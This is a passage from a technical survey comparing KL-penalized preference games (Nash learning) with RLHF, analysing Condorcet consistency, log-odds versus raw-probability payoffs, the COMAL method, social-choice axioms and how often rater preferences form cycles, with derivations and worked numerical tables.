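π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')).

The ratio of any two responses' probabilities then equals the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 51% of raters prefer y1 to y2 and there are no other responses, the policy gives y1 51% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match raters' preferences this way only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion.

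Neither raw probabilities nor log-odds achieve this in the game without a penalty, since under Bradley–Terry both lead to a single response unless there are ties. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ achieves it either. Their theorem covers payoffs that equal a constant C when both players choose the same response and f(π*(y)/π*(y')) when they choose different responses y and y', where f is smooth and doesn't depend on π* or on the number of responses n. Under Bradley–Terry, any payoff based on pairwise preferences has this form, because the preference between two responses depends only on that ratio.

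The proof starts from a property of games without a penalty. If π* gives every response some probability and is the unique solution, the payoff against it must be the same whichever response the opponent plays. Requiring this for every possible π* leads to a differential equation whose only solutions are

f(x) = C + a·(1/x + n − 1)

for some constant a. If a is zero, the payoff is constant and every policy is an equilibrium. Otherwise the payoff depends on n, which the theorem rules out. A payoff that uses n can achieve matching, but n is enormous and unknown for a language model. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a Ψ that is continuous but not smooth could work, and what happens when the game has a penalty.

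Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds game's identity with RLHF shows that a game with a penalty can produce the preference-matching policy. With β = 1 and a uniform μ, its unique equilibrium is that policy, π_β ∝ exp(r(y)). The theorem doesn't apply because the penalty changes what makes a mixture optimal. Without a penalty, a player mixes responses only when they all earn the same payoff, but the penalty makes a response's marginal payoff fall as its probability rises, so a mixture can be strictly better than any single response. The number of responses n doesn't prevent this result either, because the divergence from a uniform policy is log n minus the entropy of π, and the constant log n doesn't affect the players' choices.

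Xiao and colleagues consider penalties and bonuses that depend only on a response's own probability. They show that matching holds for every reward only with an entropy bonus whose coefficient is exactly one, plus any terms that don't affect the optimum. A KL penalty toward a non-uniform μ fails because the policy keeps part of μ's bias.

A uniform reference is practical for a short list of answers, but not for free text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, with the entropy bonus, its output was unreadable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. For the larger Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 under standard RLHF.

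Xiao and colleagues explain that meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about e^1083 strings of 100 tokens. If e^300 of them were fluent and equally rewarded, their reward would have to be about 783 higher than that of the other strings for fluent text to appear even half the time. They therefore apply a much stronger penalty to responses that don't resemble natural language. With this change, the divergence from the matching policy was 29% lower than under standard RLHF for Llama-2-7B and 41% lower for OPT-1.3B.

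### The case for raw probabilities

The main objection to log-odds payoffs is that they have no upper limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised this objection to RLHF and direct preference optimization in 2023, and it applies equally to the log-odds game. The penalty constrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty. If raters always prefer y to y', the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy never plays y' however large the penalty coefficient is.

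The table compares the two payoffs for a pair of responses with a uniform μ. The coefficients β = 4 and τ = 1 make the penalties about equally strong for mild preferences.

| Estimated preference for y | Probability of y with log-odds, β = 4 | Probability of y with raw probabilities, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.586 | 0.574 |
| 0.99 | 0.759 | 0.620 |
| 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 |

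If a preference is unanimous, dropping the losing response may be what the raters would want. The more serious problem is that small samples often look unanimous when the population isn't. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the true preference is 0.8, but the few available labels all favour the better response. With five independent labels, this happens about a third of the time. With one label per pair, the observed frequency is always zero or one. When every label favours the better response, a log-odds payoff excludes the other response, which one rater in five prefers, while the raw payoff raises the policy's probability of the better response only from 0.574 to 0.622.

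One test used three responses and one label per pair, with labels that formed a consistent ranking. Direct preference optimization converged to the top response for every penalty tested. The proposed alternative, identity preference optimization, maximizes the win rate against a fixed opponent, and it stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. For each labelled pair, its target is a finite gap of 1/(2τ) between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference policy.

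Raw probabilities are also easier to estimate than log-odds. A single label, recorded as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, equals P on average, so a developer can train on labels directly. No fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of the log-odds, because the average of any estimate computed from those labels is a polynomial in P, and the log-odds function is not. The log-odds game therefore needs a fitted preference model.

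The fitted reward model can also reduce this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is less vulnerable than direct preference optimization because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite even when all labels agree. A log-odds game that uses the same fitted reward has the RLHF policy as its equilibrium, so it gets the same protection. Zhang and colleagues limit their scores by giving every response vector unit length, and their convergence theorem requires a bounded score.

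However, a bounded payoff cannot match RLHF exactly for all rewards, because the converse proved above requires Ψ to be linear in the reward gap over the whole range. For example, if a developer caps the log-odds at ±4.6, every preference above 99% gets the same payoff. For those pairs, the payoff is no longer the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the best policy can again depend on the opponent.

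### Strength of preference

However, a bounded payoff discards information about how strong a preference is, whereas the log-odds score, as Zhang and colleagues note, can take any value. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.01 to the raw payoff but doubles the log-odds from 4.6 to 9.2. If the losing 1% are dangerous answers, making them a hundred times rarer may matter far more than the small gain in raw payoff indicates.

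Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard the same sensitivity as a possible fault, because a small gain near certainty counts as much as a large gain near an even split. Moving from 0.5 to 0.73 and moving from 0.99 to 0.996 each add about one unit of log-odds. Log-odds also measure how strongly raters agree, not how much each of them cares. A trivial preference that everyone shares has infinite log-odds, while a question that divides people evenly has log-odds of zero even if they all care deeply. The log-odds payoff therefore preserves strength of preference only if near-unanimity indicates a large benefit.

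Munos and colleagues chose to define their game with untransformed preferences, but Shi and colleagues point out that they didn't show this was better. The most direct experimental comparison is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with each payoff, using four preference or reward models. GPT-4-turbo compared the trained models' answers with its own. Log-odds training had the higher win rate in all eight comparisons from the first two rounds. In the third round, it led with both of the smaller scoring models, 44.2% to 42.1% and 48.3% to 45.6%, but trailed with both of the larger ones, 38.6% to 40.9% and 41.5% to 41.6%.

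These results are weak evidence about which equilibrium is better. In each round, the training objective penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead of a fixed μ, so the penalty coefficient acts as a step size. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, both payoffs then lead toward the same highest-reward response if training continues long enough. Log-odds change at least four times as fast as probabilities, so the log-odds payoff's early lead could come from larger steps alone.

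## What the KL penalty does to Condorcet consistency

Without a penalty, the preference game puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With any positive penalty it never does, provided that μ gives some other response positive probability. The equilibrium equation

π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ)

multiplies each response's probability under μ by a positive factor, so every response that μ can produce keeps some probability. The same is true of the RLHF policy π_β, so both methods lose exact Condorcet consistency.

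The equilibrium policy can give the Condorcet winner a small probability. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer y* to the only other response, but μ produces y* 1% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy multiplies the odds of y* by exp(0.25/0.1) ≈ 12.2, which raises its probability to about 11%. An opponent who always plays y* beats this policy 72% of the time.

### A bound on the shortfall

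Taking logarithms of the equilibrium equation gives

log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) = P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Now average both sides over responses drawn from π_τ. The left side becomes KL(π_τ, μ), and the average win rate becomes 1/2, because a policy wins half the time against itself. This determines log Z, and substituting it back gives

log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) = [P(y ≻ π_τ) − 1/2]/τ + KL(π_τ, μ).

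A Condorcet winner y* beats any policy that sometimes plays something else, so the right side is positive for y*. The penalized game therefore always gives the Condorcet winner more probability than μ does. RLHF with a fitted reward does not guarantee this. In the earlier five-rater example, the fitted reward ranks the Condorcet winner second, and the winner's probability goes to zero as β goes to zero.

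To get a numerical guarantee, suppose that y* beats every rival with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Then P(y* ≻ π_τ) − 1/2 is at least δ·(1 − π_τ(y*)). The left side of the equation is at most log(1/μ(y*)), since no probability exceeds one. Dropping the KL term, which is never negative, leaves

1 − π_τ(y*) ≤ (τ/δ)·log(1/μ(y*)).

This bound and the worked examples below follow from the published equilibrium equation but do not come from the papers named here. The table applies the bound to the two-response example, where δ = 0.25 and μ(y*) = 0.01.

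| τ | Actual probability of y* | Probability that the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0% | none |
| 0.05 | 60.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.025 | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| 0.01 | above 99.9999% | 81.6% |

The bound is empty when τ·log(1/μ(y*)) is at least δ. For a rare winner facing a single rival, this is almost exactly the point where the winner really does drop to half the probability. A general guarantee therefore can't avoid depending on the ratio of log(1/μ(y*)) to δ. For smaller τ the bound is pessimistic. Once y* has more than 1 − 2δ of the probability, it also has the highest win rate against π_τ, and feeding this back into the equilibrium equation gives

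1 − π_τ(y*) ≤ μ(y*)^(−1 − 1/(2δ))·exp(−δ/τ).

The shortfall thus eventually shrinks exponentially as τ falls. In the last row of the table, this second bound limits it to about 0.001%.

For whole texts, log(1/μ(y*)) can be enormous. If μ gives the winning text probability e^(−100), then even τ = 0.008 and a 75% majority leave the first bound empty. But the same answer usually has many wordings. Let W be a set of responses that tie with one another and each beat everything outside W with probability at least 1/2 + δ. The same argument then gives

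1 − π_τ(W) ≤ (τ/δ)·log(1/μ(W)),

where μ(W) and π_τ(W) are the total probabilities of the set. If μ expresses the winning answer in some form 1% of the time, τ = 0.008 and δ = 0.25 guarantee it at least 85% of the probability. The guarantee is useful when the model already gives the right answer now and then, and when the majority for it isn't too narrow.

### Strong penalties and the Borda score

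When τ is large, π_τ stays close to μ, so each response's win rate against π_τ is close to its win rate against μ. The equilibrium is then approximately

π_τ(y) ≈ μ(y)·[1 + (P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2)/τ].

The response that gains most relative to μ is therefore the one that most often beats a response drawn from μ. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of average win rate a Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda's voting rule. The rule rewards broad acceptability, so a response can score well by beating many alternatives even if it loses to another. Critics say that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that divide people.

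A fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate, which is also a Borda score, taken over the distribution that supplies the compared responses. If that distribution is μ, a strong penalty makes the game and RLHF order the gains the same way, even when no reward fits the preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that a fitted Bradley–Terry model with a free reward for each response reproduces every response's average win rate exactly, although it may get individual pairs wrong. Under a strong penalty the game uses only those averages, so replacing the true preferences with the fitted model barely changes the equilibrium.

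Under Bradley–Terry, the Condorcet winner has the highest win rate against every opponent, so its probability increases by the largest factor relative to μ at every τ. Only a low starting probability or a strong penalty can keep it from being the most likely response. Under other preferences, a different response may have the largest relative increase.

### A Condorcet winner that comes second

Suppose that a beats both b and c with probability 0.51, while b beats c with probability 0.99. Then a is the Condorcet winner. But when μ is uniform, a wins only 50.7% of comparisons with a draw from μ, while b wins 66% and c wins 33.3%. The table gives the equilibrium for several penalties.

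| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.384 | 0.278 |
| 0.25 | 0.378 | 0.480 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 | 0.463 | 0.500 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.622 | 0.378 | below 0.001 |
| 0.008 | 0.777 | 0.223 | below 0.001 |

The order of a and b depends on how often the opponent plays c. Subtracting the two win rates gives

P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π) = 0.01 − 0.49·π(c).

The two are equal when π(c) = 1/49. With μ uniform, a and b must then each have probability 24/49, and the win rate of each exceeds that of c by exactly 0.25. The equilibrium equation requires exp(0.25/τ) = 24, so

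τ = 0.25/log 24 ≈ 0.0787.

This is the only crossing, with b the most likely response above it and a the most likely below it. At τ = 0.008, the coefficient Munos and colleagues used for summarization, a has a probability of only 78%, and it passes 99% only when τ is below about 0.0022. The 51% majority is so narrow that even a weak penalty keeps the policy from concentrating on a.

On the same preferences, RLHF fits a reward of about 0.78 for a, 1.47 for b and zero for c, given equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, so b is the most probable response at every β. At β = 0.25, the Condorcet winner a has only 6% of the probability, down from a third under μ. Lowering β further pushes that probability toward zero, whereas in the game a lower β restores a.

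A strong penalty can favor b over the Condorcet winner, a. A policy that must stay near μ will keep producing c fairly often, and replacing some of those responses with b pleases 99 raters in 100, while replacing them with a pleases only 51. b's advantage shrinks as c becomes less likely. Because c loses to both rivals, it has less probability in equilibrium than under μ, so a can fall behind b in this example only if μ gives c more than 1/49 of the probability, or about 2%.

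### Moving the reference

The dispute over the penalty is largely about a guarantee that the equilibrium policy has in the unpenalized game, which is that it wins at least half the time against every opponent. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) object in *COMAL* that the penalized equilibrium no longer has this guarantee. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, that regularization unavoidably biases the solution as measured in the original game.

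In each round, COMAL solves the game with the KL penalty, then uses the solution as the reference policy for the next round. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in one round, but not how far it can end up from the starting model. The method follows Arkadi Nemirovski's 2004 conceptual prox-method for two-player games.

With two responses, each round multiplies the odds of y* by exp((p − 1/2)/τ), where p is the share of raters who prefer y*. T rounds with coefficient τ therefore produce the same policy as one round with coefficient τ/T. In the example with a 1% starting probability and τ = 0.1, the probability of y* rises to 11%, 60%, 95% and 99.6% in the first four rounds.

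Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a Nash policy for any fixed τ > 0, and that its divergence from a suitable Nash policy never increases. They assume that some Nash policy uses every response the starting model μ can produce. This assumption fails when there is a Condorcet winner and μ can produce any other response, because the only Nash policy then always chooses the winner. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where Condorcet consistency matters.

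The identity used for the bound fills this gap. Write π_t for the policy after round t, with π_0 = μ. Putting π_t in place of π_τ and π_(t−1) in place of μ shows that

log π_t(y*) ≥ log π_(t−1)(y*) + (δ/τ)·(1 − π_t(y*)).

The winner's probability therefore never falls. All the increases together can't exceed log(1/μ(y*)), because the winner's probability can't exceed one. The shortfall 1 − π_t(y*) is smallest in the last round, so T times that shortfall is at most the sum over all rounds, which gives

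1 − π_T(y*) ≤ τ·log(1/μ(y*)) / (δ·T).

This is the earlier bound divided by the number of rounds. It goes to zero for every τ, so a moving reference restores Condorcet consistency in the limit, assuming each round's game is solved exactly. Progress is still slow when the majority is narrow. In the example with a, b and c, with uniform μ and τ = 0.1, a overtakes b in the second round but needs about 48 rounds to reach 99%.

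Simply lowering τ would lead to the same equilibrium, but it makes the game harder to solve. In the analysis by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/τ². By that measure, one game with coefficient τ/T takes about T²/τ² steps, while T games with coefficient τ take about T/τ² in total. They also prove that the method still converges when each round's solution is only approximate. Magnetic Preference Optimization, a concurrent 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, also converges to an unpenalized equilibrium, but its theory requires an exact solution in each round.

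Updating the reference after a single step, instead of solving the game within each round, takes less computation but scores responses against the old policy rather than the new one. In the example, this lowers a's probability from 33% to 17% in the first step, because the old policy still plays c a third of the time and b does well against c. The probability of a then rises, but it takes about 18 steps to overtake that of b. Vojnović proves that under this kind of update, a Condorcet winner attracts policies that start close enough to it. If there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, every policy that plays a single response repels nearby policies. The latest policy may then never converge, although its average over time approaches a Nash policy up to a bounded error.

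A proximal method can also keep the original penalty toward the starting model, as the version by Tiapkin and colleagues does. The penalty toward the recent policy only stabilizes training, and the target is still π_τ, with the same loss of Condorcet consistency.

In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model trained with COMAL beat every rival that Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues tested, winning between 60.2% and 90.4% of comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, it won at least 56.8%. The same preference oracle that defines the game judged these comparisons, so the results show that the method is good at winning that game. They give less evidence that people would prefer its answers, particularly answers very different from those the preference model was trained on.

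### The guarantee that a fixed reference keeps

Munos and colleagues included the penalty partly for that reason. They also mention cases where the solution must stay close to a known safe policy. For a developer with either aim, the 50% guarantee against every possible opponent is stronger than necessary, because some of those opponents are policies the developer would never deploy.

The penalized equilibrium does keep a 50% guarantee against a smaller set of opponents. Since π_τ gets at least 1/2 in the penalized game against any policy π,

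P(π_τ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τ·[KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(π, μ)].

If π is no farther from μ than π_τ is, the bracket is at least zero, and π_τ wins against π at least half the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* also compares expected rewards against policies with no larger divergence. In the two-response example with τ = 0.1, the equilibrium has a divergence of 0.17. The policy that always plays y* has a divergence of 4.6, so its 72% win rate doesn't contradict the guarantee.

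A policy can also depart far from the Condorcet winner with little loss in win rate. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium of the game with a, b and c plays the Condorcet winner only 46% of the time, but no opponent beats it more than 51.3% of the time. Exact Condorcet consistency doesn't distinguish this policy from the one that loses 72% of comparisons to y*, since both fail it. A policy's win-rate disadvantage against its strongest opponent is a better measure of the penalty's harm than the probability of playing the Condorcet winner.

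In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, rather than put all the probability on a majority favourite. They use a softmax relaxation to trade off this aim against selecting the Condorcet winner. A KL penalty also leaves minority responses some probability, but their shares depend on μ and τ as well as on the raters. With μ(y*) = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the response that three quarters of the raters prefer gets 11% of the probability, less than either majority rule or proportional representation would give it.

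### Independence and regularity

Voting theorists judge a rule by its axioms, the properties it has for every set of preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries and so shares their good properties, including robustness to irrelevant alternatives. These properties carry over as the KL penalty approaches zero, but a fixed penalty can change which axioms hold.

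Ma and colleagues report four positive results from Ezgi Korkmaz's *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences* (2026) for the KL-penalized equilibrium: it satisfies population consistency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, meets a version of Pareto optimality adapted to the penalty, and is approximately strategy-proof. They warn that these results depend on the choice of penalty and do not hold for strongly convex penalties in general. The abstract of *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, which may be the same work under another title, states more broadly that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda rule behind standard RLHF fails key axioms even with regularization.

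Ma and colleagues' summary does not define the four properties, and whether the penalized equilibrium satisfies independence depends on the definition. A strict version, close to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, requires that adding or removing a third response not change the relative probability of two others. The penalized equilibrium fails this version. With uniform μ and τ = 0.25, a leads b by 51% to 49% when they are the only responses. Adding c puts b ahead of a by 48% to 38%, although raters' preferences between a and b have not changed. Korkmaz's theorem must therefore use a weaker definition.

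The penalized game violates the demanding version of independence even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. In the earlier example with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, y3 is 1.55 times as likely as y1 under the game's policy with τ = 0.25. Removing y2 raises the ratio to exp((2/3 − 1/2)/0.25) ≈ 1.95. Under the RLHF policy with β = 1, y3 is exactly twice as likely as y1 with or without y2, because the ratio depends only on the two responses' rewards and their probabilities under μ. RLHF therefore satisfies this version of independence when the Bradley–Terry reward is exactly right.

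The unpenalized game fails it as well, but only when the added response affects the equilibrium. If a Nash policy never plays a response, it is still a Nash policy after that response is removed. In the game with a, b and c, always playing a is the solution with or without c. In a cycle, removing any response changes the solution.

In *Distortion in Online Voting*, Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) use a different requirement called regularity, under which adding an alternative must never raise the probability of an existing one. They study elections in which candidates arrive one at a time and no rejected candidate can return. A rule that keeps one current choice can lower an old candidate's probability by switching to a newcomer, but it can't restore a discarded candidate. A randomized rule therefore needs regularity to work in this setting with the same probabilities at every stage.

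Maximal lotteries are not regular, meaning that adding a response can raise the probability of one already available. In the three-rater cycle, two of the three raters prefer y1 to y2, so the Nash policy never plays y2 when only those two responses are available. Adding y3, which beats y1 and loses to y2, raises y2's probability from zero to 1/3. With μ uniform over the available responses, y2's probability also rises in the penalized game when the penalty is weak, for example from 3.4% to 33.3% at τ = 0.05. When τ is above 1/(6·log 2) ≈ 0.24, y2 starts with more than 1/3 and loses probability when y3 is added, so a strong enough penalty restores regularity in this example.

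### The other axioms

Population consistency is easier to confirm. For maximal lotteries, Ma and colleagues describe it as the requirement that a lottery which is maximal for two sets of raters separately is still maximal when they are combined. The penalized version replaces the maximal lottery with π_τ. Suppose that π is the equilibrium for two groups with preferences P1 and P2, the same μ and the same τ. For each group, the win rate against π satisfies

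P(y ≻ π) = 1/2 + τ·[log(π(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π, μ)].

The right side is the same for both groups, so any weighted average of P1 and P2 also satisfies the equation, which makes π the equilibrium for the combined population. RLHF also satisfies the axiom if both groups compare responses drawn from the same distribution, because the condition for the best-fitting reward is also linear in the preferences. But the axiom is weak here, because two groups with the same Condorcet winner but different majorities usually have different penalized equilibria, and it then implies nothing about the combined policy. Without the penalty, both groups and the combined population would always choose the shared winner.

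Pareto optimality usually forbids choosing a response when every rater prefers some other available one. A KL penalty makes this impossible, since every response keeps some probability. A natural replacement compares how much responses gain. Suppose that every rater prefers y to z and that each rater has a consistent ranking. Anyone who prefers z to a third response must then also prefer y to it, so y wins at least as often as z against every third response. It also wins more often against y and z themselves. The equilibrium equation therefore gives

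π_τ(y)/μ(y) > π_τ(z)/μ(z).

The unanimously preferred response always gains more, although it may still be less likely than z if μ strongly favours z.

Approximate strategy-proofness means that a rater can gain only a little by misreporting preferences. The stability bound from the uniqueness analysis implies a form of this property. If n raters each judge every pair, one rater can change each preference probability by at most 1/n. The absolute changes in the policy's probabilities then sum to at most 1/(nτ). A rater who values every response between zero and one can gain at most half of that, or 1/(2nτ), by misreporting. With 1,000 raters, this limit is 0.005 when τ = 0.1 and 0.0625 when τ = 0.008.

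The unpenalized game has no such bound, since one rater can tip a near-tie and move all the probability to another response. But a penalty strong enough to limit manipulation also keeps the policy close to μ, even when a majority prefers something else. Suppose the Condorcet winner has a 60% majority over every rival and a probability of 0.1 under μ. The first bound above guarantees it at least 90% of the probability only if τ ≤ 0.0043, while keeping the possible gain from misreporting below 0.1 requires τ ≥ 5/n. Both conditions can hold only with about 1,150 raters or more. Preference datasets often have a single label for each pair, so one rater can have much more influence over a particular comparison than this calculation assumes.

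Maximal lotteries also satisfy cloning consistency, which means that adding a copy of one response leaves the probabilities of all the others unchanged. The penalized equilibrium keeps this property if the copies split the original's probability under μ. Copies have equal win rates, so the equilibrium equation treats them as one response with their combined probability. The property fails if μ gives every response on a list equal weight. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer y1 to y2, μ is uniform and τ = 0.25. Adding a reworded copy of y2 lowers y1's equilibrium probability from 60% to 43%, because y2 and its copy together get two thirds of μ, whereas y2 alone got half. A language model's own distribution already divides an answer's probability among its wordings, so this problem mainly affects developers who replace that distribution with a uniform one over a list of candidate responses.

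## When no reward explains the preferences

Without a penalty, reward maximization and the preference game still agree whenever the fitted reward is highest at a Condorcet winner. Exact Bradley–Terry preferences guarantee this. But real preferences come from many people, and their combined preferences usually don't follow Bradley–Terry even when each person's do. Agreement then depends on the fitted reward, which depends partly on which responses the raters compared. Unless a source is named, the worked numbers below are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from the papers.

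### Pooling raters

Suppose half the raters follow Bradley–Terry with rewards of 0, 3 and 6 for three responses, and the other half choose at random. A reward gap of 3 gives a 95% preference in the first group and 50% in the second, so the pooled preference is 72.6%. If a single Bradley–Terry reward explained the pooled preferences, doubling the gap would double the log-odds, and raters would prefer the best response to the worst 87.6% of the time. They prefer it only 74.9% of the time, because the second group stays at 50% however large the gap is. No Bradley–Terry reward fits these preferences exactly, but they still rank the responses correctly, so without a penalty the Nash policy and the reward-maximizing policy both choose the best response.

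Pooling can also destroy the order. Take three equally large groups, each following Bradley–Terry exactly, with some s > 0:

| Group | Reward of y1 | Reward of y2 | Reward of y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2s | s | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2s | s |
| C | s | 0 | 2s |

Groups A and C prefer y1 to y2 by a gap of s, and group B prefers y2 to y1 by a gap of 2s. The pooled preference is therefore

P(y1 ≻ y2) = [2σ(s) + σ(−2s)]/3.

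The logistic function flattens as the gap grows, so one gap of 2s moves the average less than two gaps of s, and the average exceeds one half for every positive s. By symmetry, majorities also prefer y2 to y3 and y3 to y1. Each majority is 52.7% for s = 1 and 63.6% for s = 3. As s grows, it approaches 2/3, the majority in the three-rater cycle from Munos and colleagues, where each rater has a firm ranking.

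Although no reward fits the preferences in this example, the two penalized policies can still coincide. If each pair is compared equally often, the three fitted rewards are equal, so RLHF returns the reference policy μ for every β. The game returns μ only if all three responses win equally often against μ, which requires μ to be uniform. The two policies are therefore identical when μ is uniform and differ otherwise.

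### How often majorities form cycles

Liu and colleagues estimate how common such cycles are. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population is described by the share of raters who hold each ranking. In a simulation that treated every combination of shares as equally likely, about 6% of populations had cyclic majorities, in line with the exact value of 1/16.

The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. They prove that if at least three raters each draw a ranking uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁·e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. A bound of the same form holds when some responses are better than others. Each response then has a positive weight λ, and each rater builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight.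 The weights must stay between fixed positive bounds as n grows.

A Condorcet winner also becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. For a fixed number of raters m, the probability that one exists falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is 1/√n for three raters and 1/n for any even number. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences, and that the game will usually produce a mixture of responses.

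The conclusion depends heavily on keeping the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues prove that their ranking model is equivalent to drawing an independent exponential waiting time for each response y, with rate λ(y), and ranking the responses from shortest time to longest. The chance that y comes before y' is then λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y')), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ. The population's preferences therefore have no cycles, and the cycles in the theorem come from sampling a small panel of raters.

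For example, if one response has a weight of 9 and all others have a weight of 1, then 90% of raters in the population prefer the first response to any given rival, so it is a Condorcet winner. But with a panel of three raters, a long enough list of responses will almost certainly include a rival that two of them rank higher. If all the weights are equal, every pair is tied in the population, and the panel's majorities are entirely sampling noise.

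Cycles are rare even in a small panel when there are few responses and their weights are unequal. If three raters rank three responses at random, a cycle forms in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. With weights of 1, 9 and 2, which match the rewards 0, log 9 and log 2 from the earlier example, the rate drops to 0.7%, and it goes to zero as the panel grows.

When P is taken from the whole population, the game therefore still agrees with RLHF if neither has a penalty. The theorem applies when a developer treats the verdicts of a small fixed panel as the preferences themselves. It can't show how often whole populations have cyclic preferences, because it assumes that every rater draws from the same weights. The three groups above have different rewards, and their cycle remains no matter how many raters take part.

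Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a real preference cycle in a large electorate. But calculations that assume random rankings or a uniform distribution over populations don't estimate how often people's preferences among a model's responses are cyclic.

### Which win rates a fitted reward reproduces

Munos and colleagues prove that even when no reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one reproduces every response's average win rate. Let ν be the distribution from which both responses in each comparison are drawn independently.

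With unlimited data, the developer maximizes

L(r) = Σ ν(y)·ν(y')·P(y ≻ y')·log σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Write S(y, y') for the fitted probability σ(r(y) − r(y')). To find the effect of raising one response's reward r(z), consider its comparisons with some y. Raters prefer z with probability P(z ≻ y), and each such verdict adds 1 − S(z, y) to the derivative. They prefer y with probability 1 − P(z ≻ y), and each of those verdicts subtracts S(z, y). Together these give

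P(z ≻ y)·[1 − S(z, y)] − [1 − P(z ≻ y)]·S(z, y) = P(z ≻ y) − S(z, y).

Summing over y with the sampling weights, the derivative of L with respect to r(z) is

ν(z)·[P(z ≻ ν) − S(z, ν)],

where S(z, ν) is the win rate of z against ν according to the fitted model. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so S(z, ν) = P(z ≻ ν) for every response that ν can produce. A finite maximum exists if every preference probability lies strictly between zero and one.

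The fitted model can be wrong about every individual pair, as in the three-group cycle, where it predicts 50% for each. But it correctly predicts each response's average win rate against ν, and responses with higher fitted rewards have higher predicted win rates. The reward therefore ranks responses by how often they beat a response sampled from ν.

If ν is uniform, this is the order given by Borda's voting rule, in which each rater gives a response one point for every response they rank below it. A response's average score is therefore the sum of its win rates against the others. Kim and colleagues describe RLHF without a penalty as an implementation of the Borda rule. *Distortion of AI Alignment* extends the equivalence to direct preference optimization and identity preference optimization, also without a penalty.

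If ν is the reference policy μ, the reward ranks responses by their win rates against μ. The gains in a strongly penalized game follow the same order.

### The effect of the sampling distribution

If the preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the true reward reproduces the win rates against every ν, so the choice of ν doesn't matter. Otherwise, the fitted model is wrong about some pair y and y', and Munos and colleagues prove that another distribution over the same responses then gives a different reward. They make y' more common among the compared responses, which gives the old reward's error on that pair more weight in y's win rate. The old reward no longer reproduces that win rate, so it can't be the best fit.

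The earlier five-rater example shows how much this can matter. Two raters rank y1 over y2 over y3, and three rank y3 over y1 over y2, so y3 is the Condorcet winner. The difference between the win rates of y3 and y1 is

P(y3 ≻ ν) − P(y1 ≻ ν) = 0.1 − 0.5·ν(y2).

The fitted reward is highest at y3 if y2 makes up less than 20% of the compared responses, and highest at y1 if y2 makes up more. Without a penalty, whether RLHF and the game agree therefore depends on how often the raters saw y2, which neither policy would ever choose.

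The game doesn't have this problem, at least in theory, because P(y ≻ y') is the same however the pair was selected. Munos and colleagues argue that this lets a developer keep the old preference model and add new data after training changes the policy, whereas a reward model needs to be fitted again. They acknowledge that with limited data a preference model also depends on the sampling, since it is more accurate where it was trained on more examples.

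Refitting the reward can bring the RLHF policy closer to the game's Nash policy. In the five-rater example with uniform sampling, a uniform μ and β = 1, the first round of RLHF reduces the probability of y2 from 33% to 11%. A reward fitted to samples from the new policy then ranks y3 first.

Suppose a developer repeats this, always keeping the penalty toward μ, until the policy π no longer changes. Then

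π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

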